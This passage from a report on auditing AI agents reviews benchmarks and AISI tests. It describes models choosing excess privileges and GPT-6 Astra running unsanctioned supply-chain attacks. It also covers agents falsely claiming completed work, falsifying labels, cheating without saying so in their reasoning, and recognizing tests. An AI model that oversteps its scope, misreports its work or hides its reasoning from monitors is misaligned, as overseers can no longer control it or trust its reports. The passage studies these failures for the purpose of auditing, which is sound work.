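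It is debatable whether those 48 later cases are faults. After finding two tools broken, a person might also try whichever other tool looked most likely to work, and all six were available. But the errors were unrelated to privileges, and such errors would be common in a real system. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reuses all 544 scenarios and adds a control in which every tool works on the first try, which separates an agent's first preference from its reaction to errors.

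General safety training did little to stop agents from choosing more privileges than they needed. Yang and colleagues applied a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its rate of choosing excess privileges rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Instructions to prefer lower privileges helped, but less so after failures. Training specifically on privilege choices lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 percent.

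FORTIS, by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), tests "skills", which are written instructions that tell an agent how to do a kind of work and which powers it may use. Its 2,143 queries cover email, online shopping and file systems. In 600 of them, the model sees short descriptions of 20 skills and picks one. Each skill has a hidden privilege level from 0 to 4, and a choice counts as excessive if its level is above the lowest that suffices. In the other 1,543 queries, the model receives the full text of an assigned skill and every tool in the domain, and names the tools it would use without running any.

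The ten models were Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1-Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.6-Max, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5. They failed on between 35.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.7) and 52.7 percent (GPT-5.4) of skill choices, mostly by going beyond what the task needed. For tool choices, the rate of this type of failure alone ranged from 43.8 to 61.2 percent. Failure rates for skill choices were between 3.3 and 16.7 percent when the wording of the request made the necessary authority clear, but between 75.3 and 87.3 percent when it suggested a broader scope than the task needed.

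The figures for tools are harder to interpret than those for skills. FORTIS treats any tool the model names outside the reference set as excess, so an extra read-only tool could count as over-privilege. The paper also multiplies the exact-match rates of the two stages and concludes that no model would get through both more than 14.3 percent of the time. It calls this an upper bound, but the real figure could be higher if the queries that are easy at one stage are also easy at the other.

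A task may not have a single minimal permission to compare with. Suppose one permission lets an agent read everybody's calendar and another lets it read and edit one person's. Either is enough to look up that person's next meeting, and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found that the minimal permission was not unique for 29.8 to 33.3 percent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its office services, compared with 3.2 percent of Google tasks. Ranking permissions by level hides such differences. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a permission that covers 11 operations and one that covers 355.

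Constructed data can also contain patterns that reveal the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that in one source for their benchmark, the capability a task needed was always listed first. A rule based only on position identified all 510 excess capabilities with no false alarms.

Tests in which coding agents carry out actions have also found that they often overstep. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), between 55.8 and 67.8 percent of runs crossed at least one boundary, across five combinations of agent and model. The instructions were incomplete, and the agents mostly guessed what the user meant and carried on. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave four agent products the same harmless request to tidy up, and three of them deleted an old settings file. These results are more direct evidence about deployed agents than a list of tool names, but how many of the guesses count as violations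 depends on where the researchers drew the boundaries.

### Being able to, tending to, and having done so

An agent's ability to leave its permitted scope is separate from its tendency to try. An evaluator can test the ability by telling the agent to do it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports such a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and set them this goal, so the result doesn't show that they would attempt it unasked. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access than AISI intended, so an inventory of the test environment would have been useful.

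Tendency is what an agent does when nobody has asked it to overstep. In its cyber tests, AISI looked for actions outside the scope of the task, which it calls cheating. Every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

In September 2026 AISI published a more specific test of tendency. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* used simulations to examine whether a pre-release model doing permitted security work would attack software projects outside its assignment. Most runs began with a summary of earlier work, like the ones agents receive when a long task no longer fits in their memory. This let AISI study the later stages of a task without running all of it, and control what the model knew at that point. Such summaries had played a part in an earlier incident at AISI.

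Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. The attacks included deceiving the simulated projects' developers. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an out-of-scope attack. It often requested permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

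OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which screen for this kind of activity, were off, and AISI thought they would probably have blocked much of it. The starting situations also resembled known problem cases, so 29.2 percent is not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra would do this in ordinary use. The gap between the models reflects ability as well as tendency, so an older model may have scored lower partly because it was less able to complete an attack.

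Neither kind of test can show that an agent has overstepped its scope in a real deployment. An investigator needs records of actual runs to show that. AISI, for example, found out-of-scope actions in the records of 10 of 122 cyber tests it had run itself.

### What a clean test supports

Suppose the document agent handles 300 test requests without breaking its contract. Its true violation rate could still be above zero. If each run has the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others, the probability of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a violation rate of 1 percent, the agent would complete 300 runs without a violation about 4.9 percent of the time.

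The upper 95 percent bound is the value of p at which all n runs would be clean with a probability of 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean runs give a bound of about 3 percent, and 3,000 give about 0.1 percent. For ten clean runs, the approximation gives 30 percent, while the exact formula gives about 26 percent.

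Even a 1 percent bound is weak assurance for an agent that runs often. If the firm runs it 10,000 times a month, that bound still allows 100 violations a month. The auditor would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one violation a month.

The calculation also assumes the auditor notices every violation. If the check catches a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(ns). The judge model in *Claw-Eval* caught 15 of 27 violations. At that rate, 300 apparently clean runs would support a bound of 1.8 percent instead of 1 percent.

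Repeating requests can make a test sample look larger than it is. Running ten requests thirty times each gives 300 runs but covers only ten situations, and if the model's settings remove most of the randomness, the repeats add hardly any information.

More seriously, the bound holds only for the mix of situations in the test. Gemini 3 Flash failed on 4.5 percent of the plainly worded tool queries in FORTIS and on 97.8 percent of those where a broader tool was more convenient. An auditor who tested only the first kind would have a precise estimate for it but would badly underestimate the failure rate on the second. If 5 percent of the document agent's real work is of a kind missing from the 300 requests, the agent could break its contract in all of those cases. The bound on its overall failure rate would then be about 6 percent, and more runs of the same test would never bring it below 5 percent.

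### When the model recognizes the test

Test runs can also differ from deployment because the model detects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Help Net Security reports that AISI considered this the main limitation of its September simulation. A September 9 revision of OpenAI's safety documentation, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It tells readers to consider such results together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

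Recognizing a test could bias the results in either direction. A model might behave better because it expects to be graded, in which case 3/n bounds only its rate of violations under observation. Or it might behave worse because it believes the targets are fake. The model's true tendency could therefore be higher or lower than the one measured in AISI's simulation.

One response is to make tests more realistic, as AISI did by starting from summaries of earlier work, but this is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

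Evaluators can also search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. OpenAI tracks "verbalized metagaming", its term for reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. If the search showed that the document agent had recognized 270 of the 300 requests as tests, the auditor could exclude those, but the remaining 30 would support a bound of only about 10 percent. The search also misses anything the model doesn't write down. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and they may also leave out that they recognized a test.

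Evidence of a violation is weakened less than evidence of compliance when the model recognizes that it is in a simulation. The violation still shows that the model will act that way under at least some conditions. AISI concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents that GPT-6 Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

Another response is to rely less on the model's restraint. Li and colleagues found that models overstepped a skill's limits even when given those limits in writing, and they recommend enforcing permissions outside the model. A mail gateway that rejects every address but the lawyer's works the same way whether or not the agent thinks it is in a test. AISI also suggests that sandboxing and monitoring may be necessary, but warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping sandboxes and harder to oversee.

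## What does the system keep in memory?

A mail gateway that accepts only the lawyer's address controls what leaves the firm, but not what the document agent keeps. If the agent saves a client's bank details, they may appear weeks later in someone else's session. An auditor therefore has to check across sessions and examine several memory stores that work in different ways.

### Where an agent keeps information

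| Kind of memory | Example in the document agent | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Context window (the text the model receives at one step) | The client's documents and the latest messages | The exact prompts, if the harness saved them |
| Stored facts | The client's account number | Each entry, plus its owner, date and source if the store records them |
| Summaries and inferred profiles | "This client tends to pay late" | The text, and the evidence for it if the model's inputs survive |
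| Retrieval index (numerical versions of entries, used for searching by meaning) | A list of numbers standing for the account note | What a query returns, and whether deleted entries are still in the index |
| Files the agent writes for itself | Working notes in the shared folder | The contents, and changes between snapshots |
| Model weights | Whatever the model learned in training | Answers to test questions, but no list of entries |

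Auditors can easily overlook files when they check what a system keeps in memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which some agents, after losing their dedicated memory tool, used shared files to pass goals on to later agents.

Weights and external memory also need separate checks. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), researchers used three methods to train each of two models to forget certain information. When they attached a memory store, five of the six resulting models got better at answering questions about that information.

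Recent research suggests four steps for auditing an agent's memory:

1. Trace each entry to the messages, documents or tool results behind it.
2. Check which users and agents can read it.
3. Test whether it changes what the agent does later.
4. After a deletion, search for copies, including any that the model wrote in its own words.

### Tracing entries to their source

Stored information is hard to trace to its source because the model writes much of it itself. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) ran long two-person conversations through a memory system, where a small model wrote 967 facts and summaries from 2,795 turns of dialogue. For each one, the model's input included earlier messages and retrieved memories as well as the newest message, and any of them could have influenced what it wrote.

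Researchers compared two ways of recording the sources of a memory entry. The broad rule lists everything in the model's context when it wrote the entry, while the narrow rule lists only the three items most similar to the entry. When the researchers deleted 35 planted secrets and everything the narrow rule traced to them, the remaining entries still revealed what three of the secrets were about. Deleting everything the broad rule traced left no such entries, but that rule linked the average entry to 167 earlier turns. The broad rule shows what could have influenced an entry, but someone still has to read the sources to check whether they support it.

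### Who can read an entry

An auditor can log in as one user or agent and request entries that belong to another, in every way the store allows. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports such a test. An agent with a low trust level could fetch another group's row if it had the row's identifier, because the program checked only that the agent and the row belonged to the same customer. After a fix, all 36 repeat attempts failed.

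An agent's failure to reveal a secret when asked is weaker evidence. In *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal memory assistants, agents often kept a secret only because they had failed to find it. One search-based system's top ten results left out the session containing the secret for 76.7 percent of the 73 protected facts. An auditor can test whether the agent follows the restriction by putting the entry containing the secret directly into its context and asking again.

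Shared memory can also change where leaks happen. *PiSAs* (2026), a privacy benchmark for agents with several users, found that information reached people who shouldn't see it in 14.9 to 28.0 percent of cases without memory, and in 35.6 to 50.0 percent when agents had both private and shared memory. The agents sent each other fewer messages because they could read the same information from shared memory. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a way to locate such leaks. Testers plant invented private facts in ordinary-looking files, then check whether the agent opened the files and whether the facts reached the text passed to the memory writer, the user's own store or another user's store.

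Whether a leak does harm depends on what the agent does with the information. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a store of 763 logins from 99 simulated users. For 84.7 percent of the apps that a task required, the agent's search returned somebody else's login. The agents rarely used those logins. In the two main tests with one model, they did so in 0 of 60 runs and 3 of 60 runs.

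The researchers then created a harder case by replacing the user's login with another person's that had no owner's name. All seven models used the other person's login in at least 80 percent of runs, another example of Hardy's confused deputy, here with authority that came from memory. Depending on the model, the agent changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 of 35 runs. In 29 runs by three of the models, the agent passed the benchmark's official check while using another person's access.

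Naming the owner in each note cut misuse from 92 of 305 pairs of runs to 1 in a comparison where only the names differed, although three of the models had rarely misused the unnamed notes either. A wrong name brought much of the misuse back. According to *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents sometimes applied other users' preferences despite source labels and instructions not to. Keeping each user's entries in a separate store is safer than relying on the model to follow the labels.

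### Whether an entry changes later actions

A memory entry can be harmful even if only the right person can read it. Suppose a supplier's document gives payment details that are valid until the end of June, and the agent saves them without the date. In July it may pay the wrong account. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) use this example in *MemSecBench* to show how planted content can affect a later session that involves no attack.

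Their benchmark has 310 cases, which they ran on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. In each case, the agent encounters the planted content during ordinary work. The researchers check whether its meaning reached the memory store, then make two copies of that state. In one copy, the agent gets a normal task that the entry could affect, and in the other, it is asked to clean up its memory. The planted content persisted in 84.2 percent of all cases, and in 50.3 percent it went on to cause the harmful result defined for the case. In 56.1 percent of the cases where the content had persisted, clean-up removed it and kept every legitimate memory the case required.

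These rates measure what happens once planted content has reached the agent, not how often attackers get it there. The judge model was also one of the three models tested, though it agreed with each of two human annotators on about 91 percent of a sample of 500 records. A strength of the design is that the verdict on a clean-up depends on what is in the store afterwards, not on the agent's claim to have deleted something.

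The auditor could copy the document agent's memory, remove one entry from the copy, and run the agent on the same task several times with each version. If the agent mentions the bank details only when the entry is present, the entry is the likely cause.

### Whether a deletion reached the copies

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that most methods of "forgetting" only make old entries less likely to come up in a search. Others delete the entry the user can see but leave summaries and index entries based on it in place.

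*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) used matched pairs of agents to test whether a secret could still be recovered after the message containing it was deleted. One agent in each pair received an invented secret and built a summary of its memory before the original message was deleted. The other went through the same steps without ever receiving the secret. A single direct question recovered the secret from 136 of 200 agents in the first group and none in the second, so the answers could not have come from guessing. The "summary" was just the stored messages joined together, so a copy of the secret was certain to survive. In a separate test, only the labelled parts of the secret and a public rule for combining them survived, but three models still reconstructed it in 62 to 99 percent of cases.

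Saleh and colleagues also show how an audit can miss a leak. Two models scored zero because the program that read their answers expected a different format from the one requested, although about three quarters of their replies contained the secret. An auditor should therefore keep the raw replies.

The figures are lower for summaries written by a model. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted only the original and could still extract a planted secret from the summaries in about 20 percent of cases. For one model, they also measured the rate without any deletion, and it was the same. Once they rewrote, removed or redacted the summaries as well, they recovered nothing. This test had only 50 cases, and it searched for exact strings, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

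An auditor also has to search the underlying files. Ameur and colleagues ran mem0, an open-source memory program, on six messages containing three secrets, then deleted everything it found about the secrets. The active memories no longer contained them, but all three secrets were still on disk. The program's history table keeps the text of deleted memories by design, and the search index's database file also still contained that text.

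Their own remedy encrypts every entry with a key that depends on the keys of all its sources. Destroying the key to one message makes everything derived from it unreadable, even in backups. In their largest test, after ordinary deletion, someone with all the files and current keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets, or at least their topics. When each entry had its own independent key, 67 still leaked through facts and summaries the model had written, while none leaked with the new method.

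But it can also erase many other entries. If an entry depends on f turns of conversation and users delete a random share p of all turns, its chance of surviving is about (1 − p)ᶠ. When users delete 1 percent of turns, an entry based on 4 turns has a 96 percent chance of surviving, compared with 37 percent for one based on 100 turns. In the largest test, deleting 1 percent of turns erased 73.0 percent of entries when the model summarized whole sessions, and 3.8 percent when it worked on four turns at a time. The shorter windows also led to better answers. All the models in these tests were small, so larger ones may copy secrets more or less often.

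Deletion tests can also err by rewarding an agent that forgets everything. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) uses 50 dialogues and 1,742 questions to test whether an agent removes the requested information and keeps the rest. It, too, found that deleted information remained retrievable.

### A companion agent whose memory did not build up

The four steps all start from existing entries, so they can miss a memory that silently loses information. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) found this fault in Lita, a companion agent they had built. Nine of their colleagues at a Japanese IT company used it for about a month on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Lita could start conversations as well as reply.

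Besides the last 20 turns of conversation, Lita had three layers of long-term memory. The first held facts about each user. The second, the user model, held observations about each user's habits. The third, the "self-narrative", held Lita's observations about itself. The last two were meant to build up over time. Each new entry started with a confidence of 0.3, and if a later observation matched it, the program would raise the confidence by 0.1 instead of storing a duplicate.

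After the month, the researchers compared three kinds of evidence. The first was Lita's self-description. They had a language model draft a short self-portrait and seven statements from the self-narrative, and Ikeda revised the drafts. The second came from the nine users, who rated how well the statements fitted the Lita they had met and answered other questions about its memory and their relationship with it. The third was the source code and complete write logs, which the researchers used to check whether each memory mechanism had run. They judged each claim supported, contradicted or unresolved.

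The logs contained 839 writes. All 253 facts about users survived, and Lita retrieved 39 of them more than once. But across the 402 writes to the user model and the 184 to the self-narrative, every entry's confidence stayed at 0.3, and neither layer merged any entries.

The cause was a similarity test that both layers used. It split each entry into words at the spaces and required two entries to share at least three words. Japanese doesn't normally put spaces between words, so the program treated each entry as one long word, and no two entries could match. The design also included a weekly consolidation of the self-narrative, but the program never called it.

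When a layer was full, the program was supposed to discard the entry with the lowest confidence. Since all entries had the same confidence, it discarded the oldest. Only 106 of the 402 observations about users survived, a loss of 73.6 percent. The defect wasn't the only cause. The user model had room for 12 observations per person, or 120 across the ten accounts (one was Ikeda's own), so at least 70 percent of the observations could not have been kept as separate entries. A working test would have merged some of them and given the program a better basis for choosing which to keep. The limit is also much of the reason the most talkative user lost the most, keeping 12 of 61 observations, while the least talkative kept 10 of 15.

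The ratings showed little sign of the fault. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, users rated Lita's recall of earlier conversations at an average of 66.7 percent and its understanding of their interests at an average of 50 percent. The researchers judged that the evidence supported the claim of recall. They found that the mechanism intended to produce understanding had not run, but left open whether Lita understood its users in some other way, since the surviving observations still reached the model. Only one of the nine users agreed that Lita was changing through its conversations. Ikeda and Ishikawa suggest that people notice when an agent remembers something, and sometimes when it forgets, but cannot notice hundreds of discarded observations.

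They then replayed the 184 self-narrative writes with a language model in place of the broken test. The model made one merge when it merged only entries that recorded the same specific discovery, and 47 when it merged any entry that added nothing new about Lita. In the second case, two entries reached the confidence level at which the program would have labeled them settled. The replay can't show how a repaired Lita would have behaved, because different memories would have led to different conversations and so to different entries.

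The second criterion was also unstable. Two human coders applied it to 100 pairs of entries and agreed on 58, hardly better than chance. Adjusting for the language model's errors raised the estimated share of merged writes from 25.5 to 37.5 percent, with an interval from 22.0 to 55.7 percent.

The sample was small, and the interval for the recall rating runs from 50.0 to 81.5 percent, so even the favourable view of Lita's memory is uncertain. The users were colleagues of the researchers, most sessions lasted under five minutes, and there was no comparison group. The questionnaire was anonymous, so nobody can tell whether the people who lost the most observations gave the lowest ratings. The finding that two layers never merged anything doesn't depend on the number of users, because it comes from the code and the complete logs. The number of other agents with similar faults is unknown.

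### What a list of current contents leaves out

Lita's users could list what it had stored and inferred about them. By the end, the most talkative user would have seen 12 plausible observations and no sign of the 49 that were no longer stored. To detect such losses, an auditor needs the write history, or at least a count of entries written, merged and discarded.

A list also doesn't show where an entry came from. "This client tends to pay late" may be something an employee said or the model's guess from two invoices. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a claim in a user's profile may also stay active after the interaction behind it is gone. Some inferences don't appear in the store at all. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests whether agents combine several stored records and disclose private information that nobody told them. An auditor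 who reads the entries one at a time could easily miss such an inference.

A user also can't tell from a list which entries the agent has used. Lita's self-narrative had 50 entries by the end, but the model received only eight at a time. To see what the model received, an auditor needs a record of each retrieval. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, includes such a record. A retrieved entry may still have made no difference to the answer, and the agent's own account of why it acted may be wrong.

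### The privacy cost of a write history

Users have good reasons to want a full history, because without one they can't find out what an agent inferred about them, or whether it ever stored something it shouldn't have. But a full history is a second copy of everything they said, including what they later asked the agent to forget. Some designs accept this. *Verifiable Memory* (2026), for example, hides a deleted entry from ordinary searches but keeps its text and the reason for deletion for inspection. That suits an investigator better than a user who wanted the information gone. (Action logs raise the same conflict.)

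When several users share a memory store, an entry about one person may draw on another person's messages. Showing the first person a complete list of the entry's sources could then reveal what the other said in private.

Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on what evidence a system may collect and keep. If a record lacks a field that a check requires, the result of that check is unresolved, even if the system has logged plenty of other data. A firm therefore has to decide which checks it wants to be able to run before it decides what to delete.

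Some checks don't need the text of anyone's conversations. Counts of writes and merges, together with the confidence values, would have exposed Lita's fault, so an operator could keep these after deleting the text. Tracing a deletion, however, requires a record of which entries came from which. Ameur and colleagues leave that record readable in their encrypted store, and acknowledge that it reveals that a deleted message existed and how many entries came from it. Replacing the text with a plain checksum may not hide it. If the text was a five-digit door code, anyone with the checksum could compute the checksums of all 100,000 possible codes and see which one matches.

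A firm could keep the full text of the history for a few weeks, or delete it sooner on request, and then keep only the counts and links. An auditor who arrives after the text is gone could still confirm that a deletion reached every recorded copy of the client's bank details, but could not check whether the agent was right to infer that the client tends to pay late.

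## Can the system's account of its own actions be believed?

Suppose the document agent tells the employee at the end of a session that it read every document in the client's folder and emailed the summary to the lawyer. The employee asks why the summary leaves out one contract, and the agent answers that the contract had expired. The harness may also have saved the text the model generated before each step, which researchers call reasoning text or chain of thought. An auditor has to test each of these accounts differently.

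| Account | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Report of what it did | "I emailed the summary to the lawyer" | Match it with records of the run |
| Stated reason | "I left out the contract because it had expired" | Change the supposed cause and run the agent again |
| Reasoning text written before the action | "This contract is long and I have enough already" | See whether a reader can tell from it what the agent did or what influenced it |

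### Matching a report with the log

The auditor first splits the report into separate claims, since one sentence can contain a true claim and a false one. Each claim then needs a log entry that shows the same action on the same version of the same object. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that said its fix was already in a pull request, a set of changes that a developer proposes for shared code. The agent had uploaded the fix, but somebody had merged the pull request more than an hour before the fix existed, so the merge could not have included it.

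A claim about an outcome needs a log entry for the step that checked the outcome. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files but never running them. A claim not to have done something holds only if no entry in a complete log contradicts it. Claims about memory can be checked the same way if the write history survives, as it did for Lita.

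The auditor then picks out the actions in the log that matter under the firm's policy and looks for each one in the report.

Suppose the agent reports 10 actions, and a complete log contains 8 of them. The log holds 12 actions that matter, including those 8.

- Confirmed claims: 8 of 10, or 80 percent.
- Disclosed actions: 8 of 12, or 67 percent.

The two false claims might be about documents the agent never opened. The four undisclosed actions might include opening a second client's folder and saving bank details to memory. An auditor needs both the percentage of claims that are true and the percentage of actions that were disclosed, because an agent that reported a single true action would score 100 percent on the first and 8 percent on the second. The auditor also has to check what the four undisclosed actions were, since an undisclosed email to a stranger matters more than an undisclosed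 draft.

If the log may have gaps, the two unmatched claims are unresolved instead of contradicted. The disclosure figure becomes uncertain as well, because nobody knows how many relevant actions are missing from the log. (Whether an outsider can trust a log that the harness wrote is a separate question.)

An agent's admission that it was wrong doesn't make up for gaps in the records. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, but left 56 unresolved because the records didn't show the state of the work.

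Delegating work to subagents adds another source of error. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on its subagents' claims without verifying them. An auditor therefore needs the subagents' logs too. Without them, a true report of a subagent's work will look false.

### How often agents misreport their work

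Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37 percent). They counted claims that went beyond the evidence as unfaithful, and some of those may have been true. The reports contained about six checkable claims each, so the share of individual claims that were unfaithful must be much lower.

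Of the withdrawn claims that the researchers could classify, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. These overstated claims often accompanied real work. For example, one agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong place.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 679 user reports, 10.3 percent of its collection, as cases where an agent misrepresented its own actions. This figure doesn't measure how common the problem is, because people who write about an agent's failures are not a random sample of users.

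Smyth and colleagues tested the behaviour under controlled conditions with OverclaimBench. They asked twelve models to review every file in a collection, in five scenarios that included a security audit and a set of mathematical proofs. The files fit in each model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. A program then checked which files' contents had reached the agent or its subagents. It counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file had reached them.

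Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9 percent. In 409 of those runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in the remaining 152 it admitted the gap. Together, the false claims and silent omissions made up 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews. That share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

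The false claims hid failures. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32 percent. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 77 percent, but their users knew that the files needed another review.

These percentages come from demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios hard to review thoroughly, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and developed them mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Actual coverage was measured from the tool calls, but a model judge also decided what each agent had claimed to cover.

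Developers now publish their own tests of whether agents report their work truthfully. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers false claims about completed actions, verification, tool access and background work in coding tasks. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, Sol failed to mention that the search tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the prompt its own products use to discourage it, so neither comparison estimates how often users receive a false report. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for Claude 5 models also include scores for "false completion claims".

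Asking the agent to confirm its report is a poor check. Apollo Research tested Astra for OpenAI and found that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction.

Because matching by hand is slow, researchers have tried using models for it, with mixed results. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that caught 87 percent of unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. The same model, given just a one-sentence request, caught only 60 percent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model judge that accepted too many claims. It marked 67 percent of a sample of 99 claims as supported, while a person reading the same logs marked 36 percent. The two researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

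### What reports leave out

Agents' reports are much shorter than their logs. In 5,115 SWE-chat sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports referred to an average of 9.4 percent of the recorded actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made only four claims, too few to disclose nearly all of them. An auditor should therefore calculate disclosure over the actions that matter, as in the example with 12, and not over every file the agent opened.

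The low figure is therefore not a sign of dishonesty. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Because incomplete reports are normal, people can't rely on them to tell when a session has gone wrong.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports resemble what the agent planned more than what it did. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six action types, such as read, write and execute. C(R, P) is the largest share of the report's sequence that also appears, in the same order, in the plan. C(R, L) is the same for the log. Their index is

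C(R, P) − C(R, L).

Suppose the agent planned to read, write and execute, and reports doing all three, but the log shows read, write, read. The report matches the plan on all three actions and the log on two, so the index is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

The index had a median of zero across 2,327 sessions, but it rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation follows from how the index is calculated. If the log contains the whole plan in order, anything the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the index can be positive only when the agent has departed from its plan. The result is still a reason to check abandoned steps first, since a report that follows the original plan will look reasonable to the person who approved the plan.

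### Testing a stated reason

In an intervention test, the auditor treats the agent's stated reason as a claim about cause and effect. The auditor changes only one cue, as when testing a memory entry, and sees whether the action changes. If it does, the auditor checks whether the agent's explanation names that cue.

Suppose the folder contains an odd invoice, and the auditor wonders whether a note calling the supplier a friend of the managing partner affects how the agent treats it. Without the note, the agent fails to flag the invoice in 20 of 100 runs. With the note, it fails to flag it in 60 of 100. Leaving sampling error aside, the note made the difference in at least 40 of those 60 runs. If the agent mentions the note in its explanations for only 10 of the 60, it disclosed the note's influence in at most a quarter of the runs the note changed. The auditor still can't tell which runs those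 were. Repeating the test with an irrelevant note would help show whether any extra text makes the agent less careful.

The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer or an answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning text mentioned using it on average 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for R1. Both models are now old, and answering a question is simpler than a long task with tools.

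Some of OpenAI's 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra change an agent's environment and measure whether a second model, the monitor, can detect that a cue influenced the agent. The score is the share of influenced cases the monitor correctly identifies multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases it correctly identifies, so a monitor that labels every case as influenced scores zero.

On two sets of tests, one about patients' opinions in health questions and one about destructive actions, Astra's reasoning text was less revealing than Sol's even when both were long. The cue changed Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning text seemed independent of the cue. In the health questions, however, Astra's final answers cited the cue more often than Sol's did. The reason a model states in its final answer can therefore become more accurate while its reasoning text becomes less accurate, so the auditor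 should score them separately.

An intervention test covers only the cues somebody thinks to vary. It also tests new runs, which may differ from the one under investigation. The auditor needs the saved prompts, memory and tool results to match the original run as closely as possible.

The auditor can also test the reason the agent gave. If the agent left out the contract because it had expired, changing the expiry date to a future one in a copy should make the agent include it. If the agent still leaves the contract out in many runs, expiry is probably not the whole explanation.

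### How much the reasoning text reveals

Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what actually led to the action. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to detect what the model did or what influenced the model. Text can be monitorable without being a full or exact account, for instance if it mentions a forbidden shortcut but gives a muddled reason for taking it.

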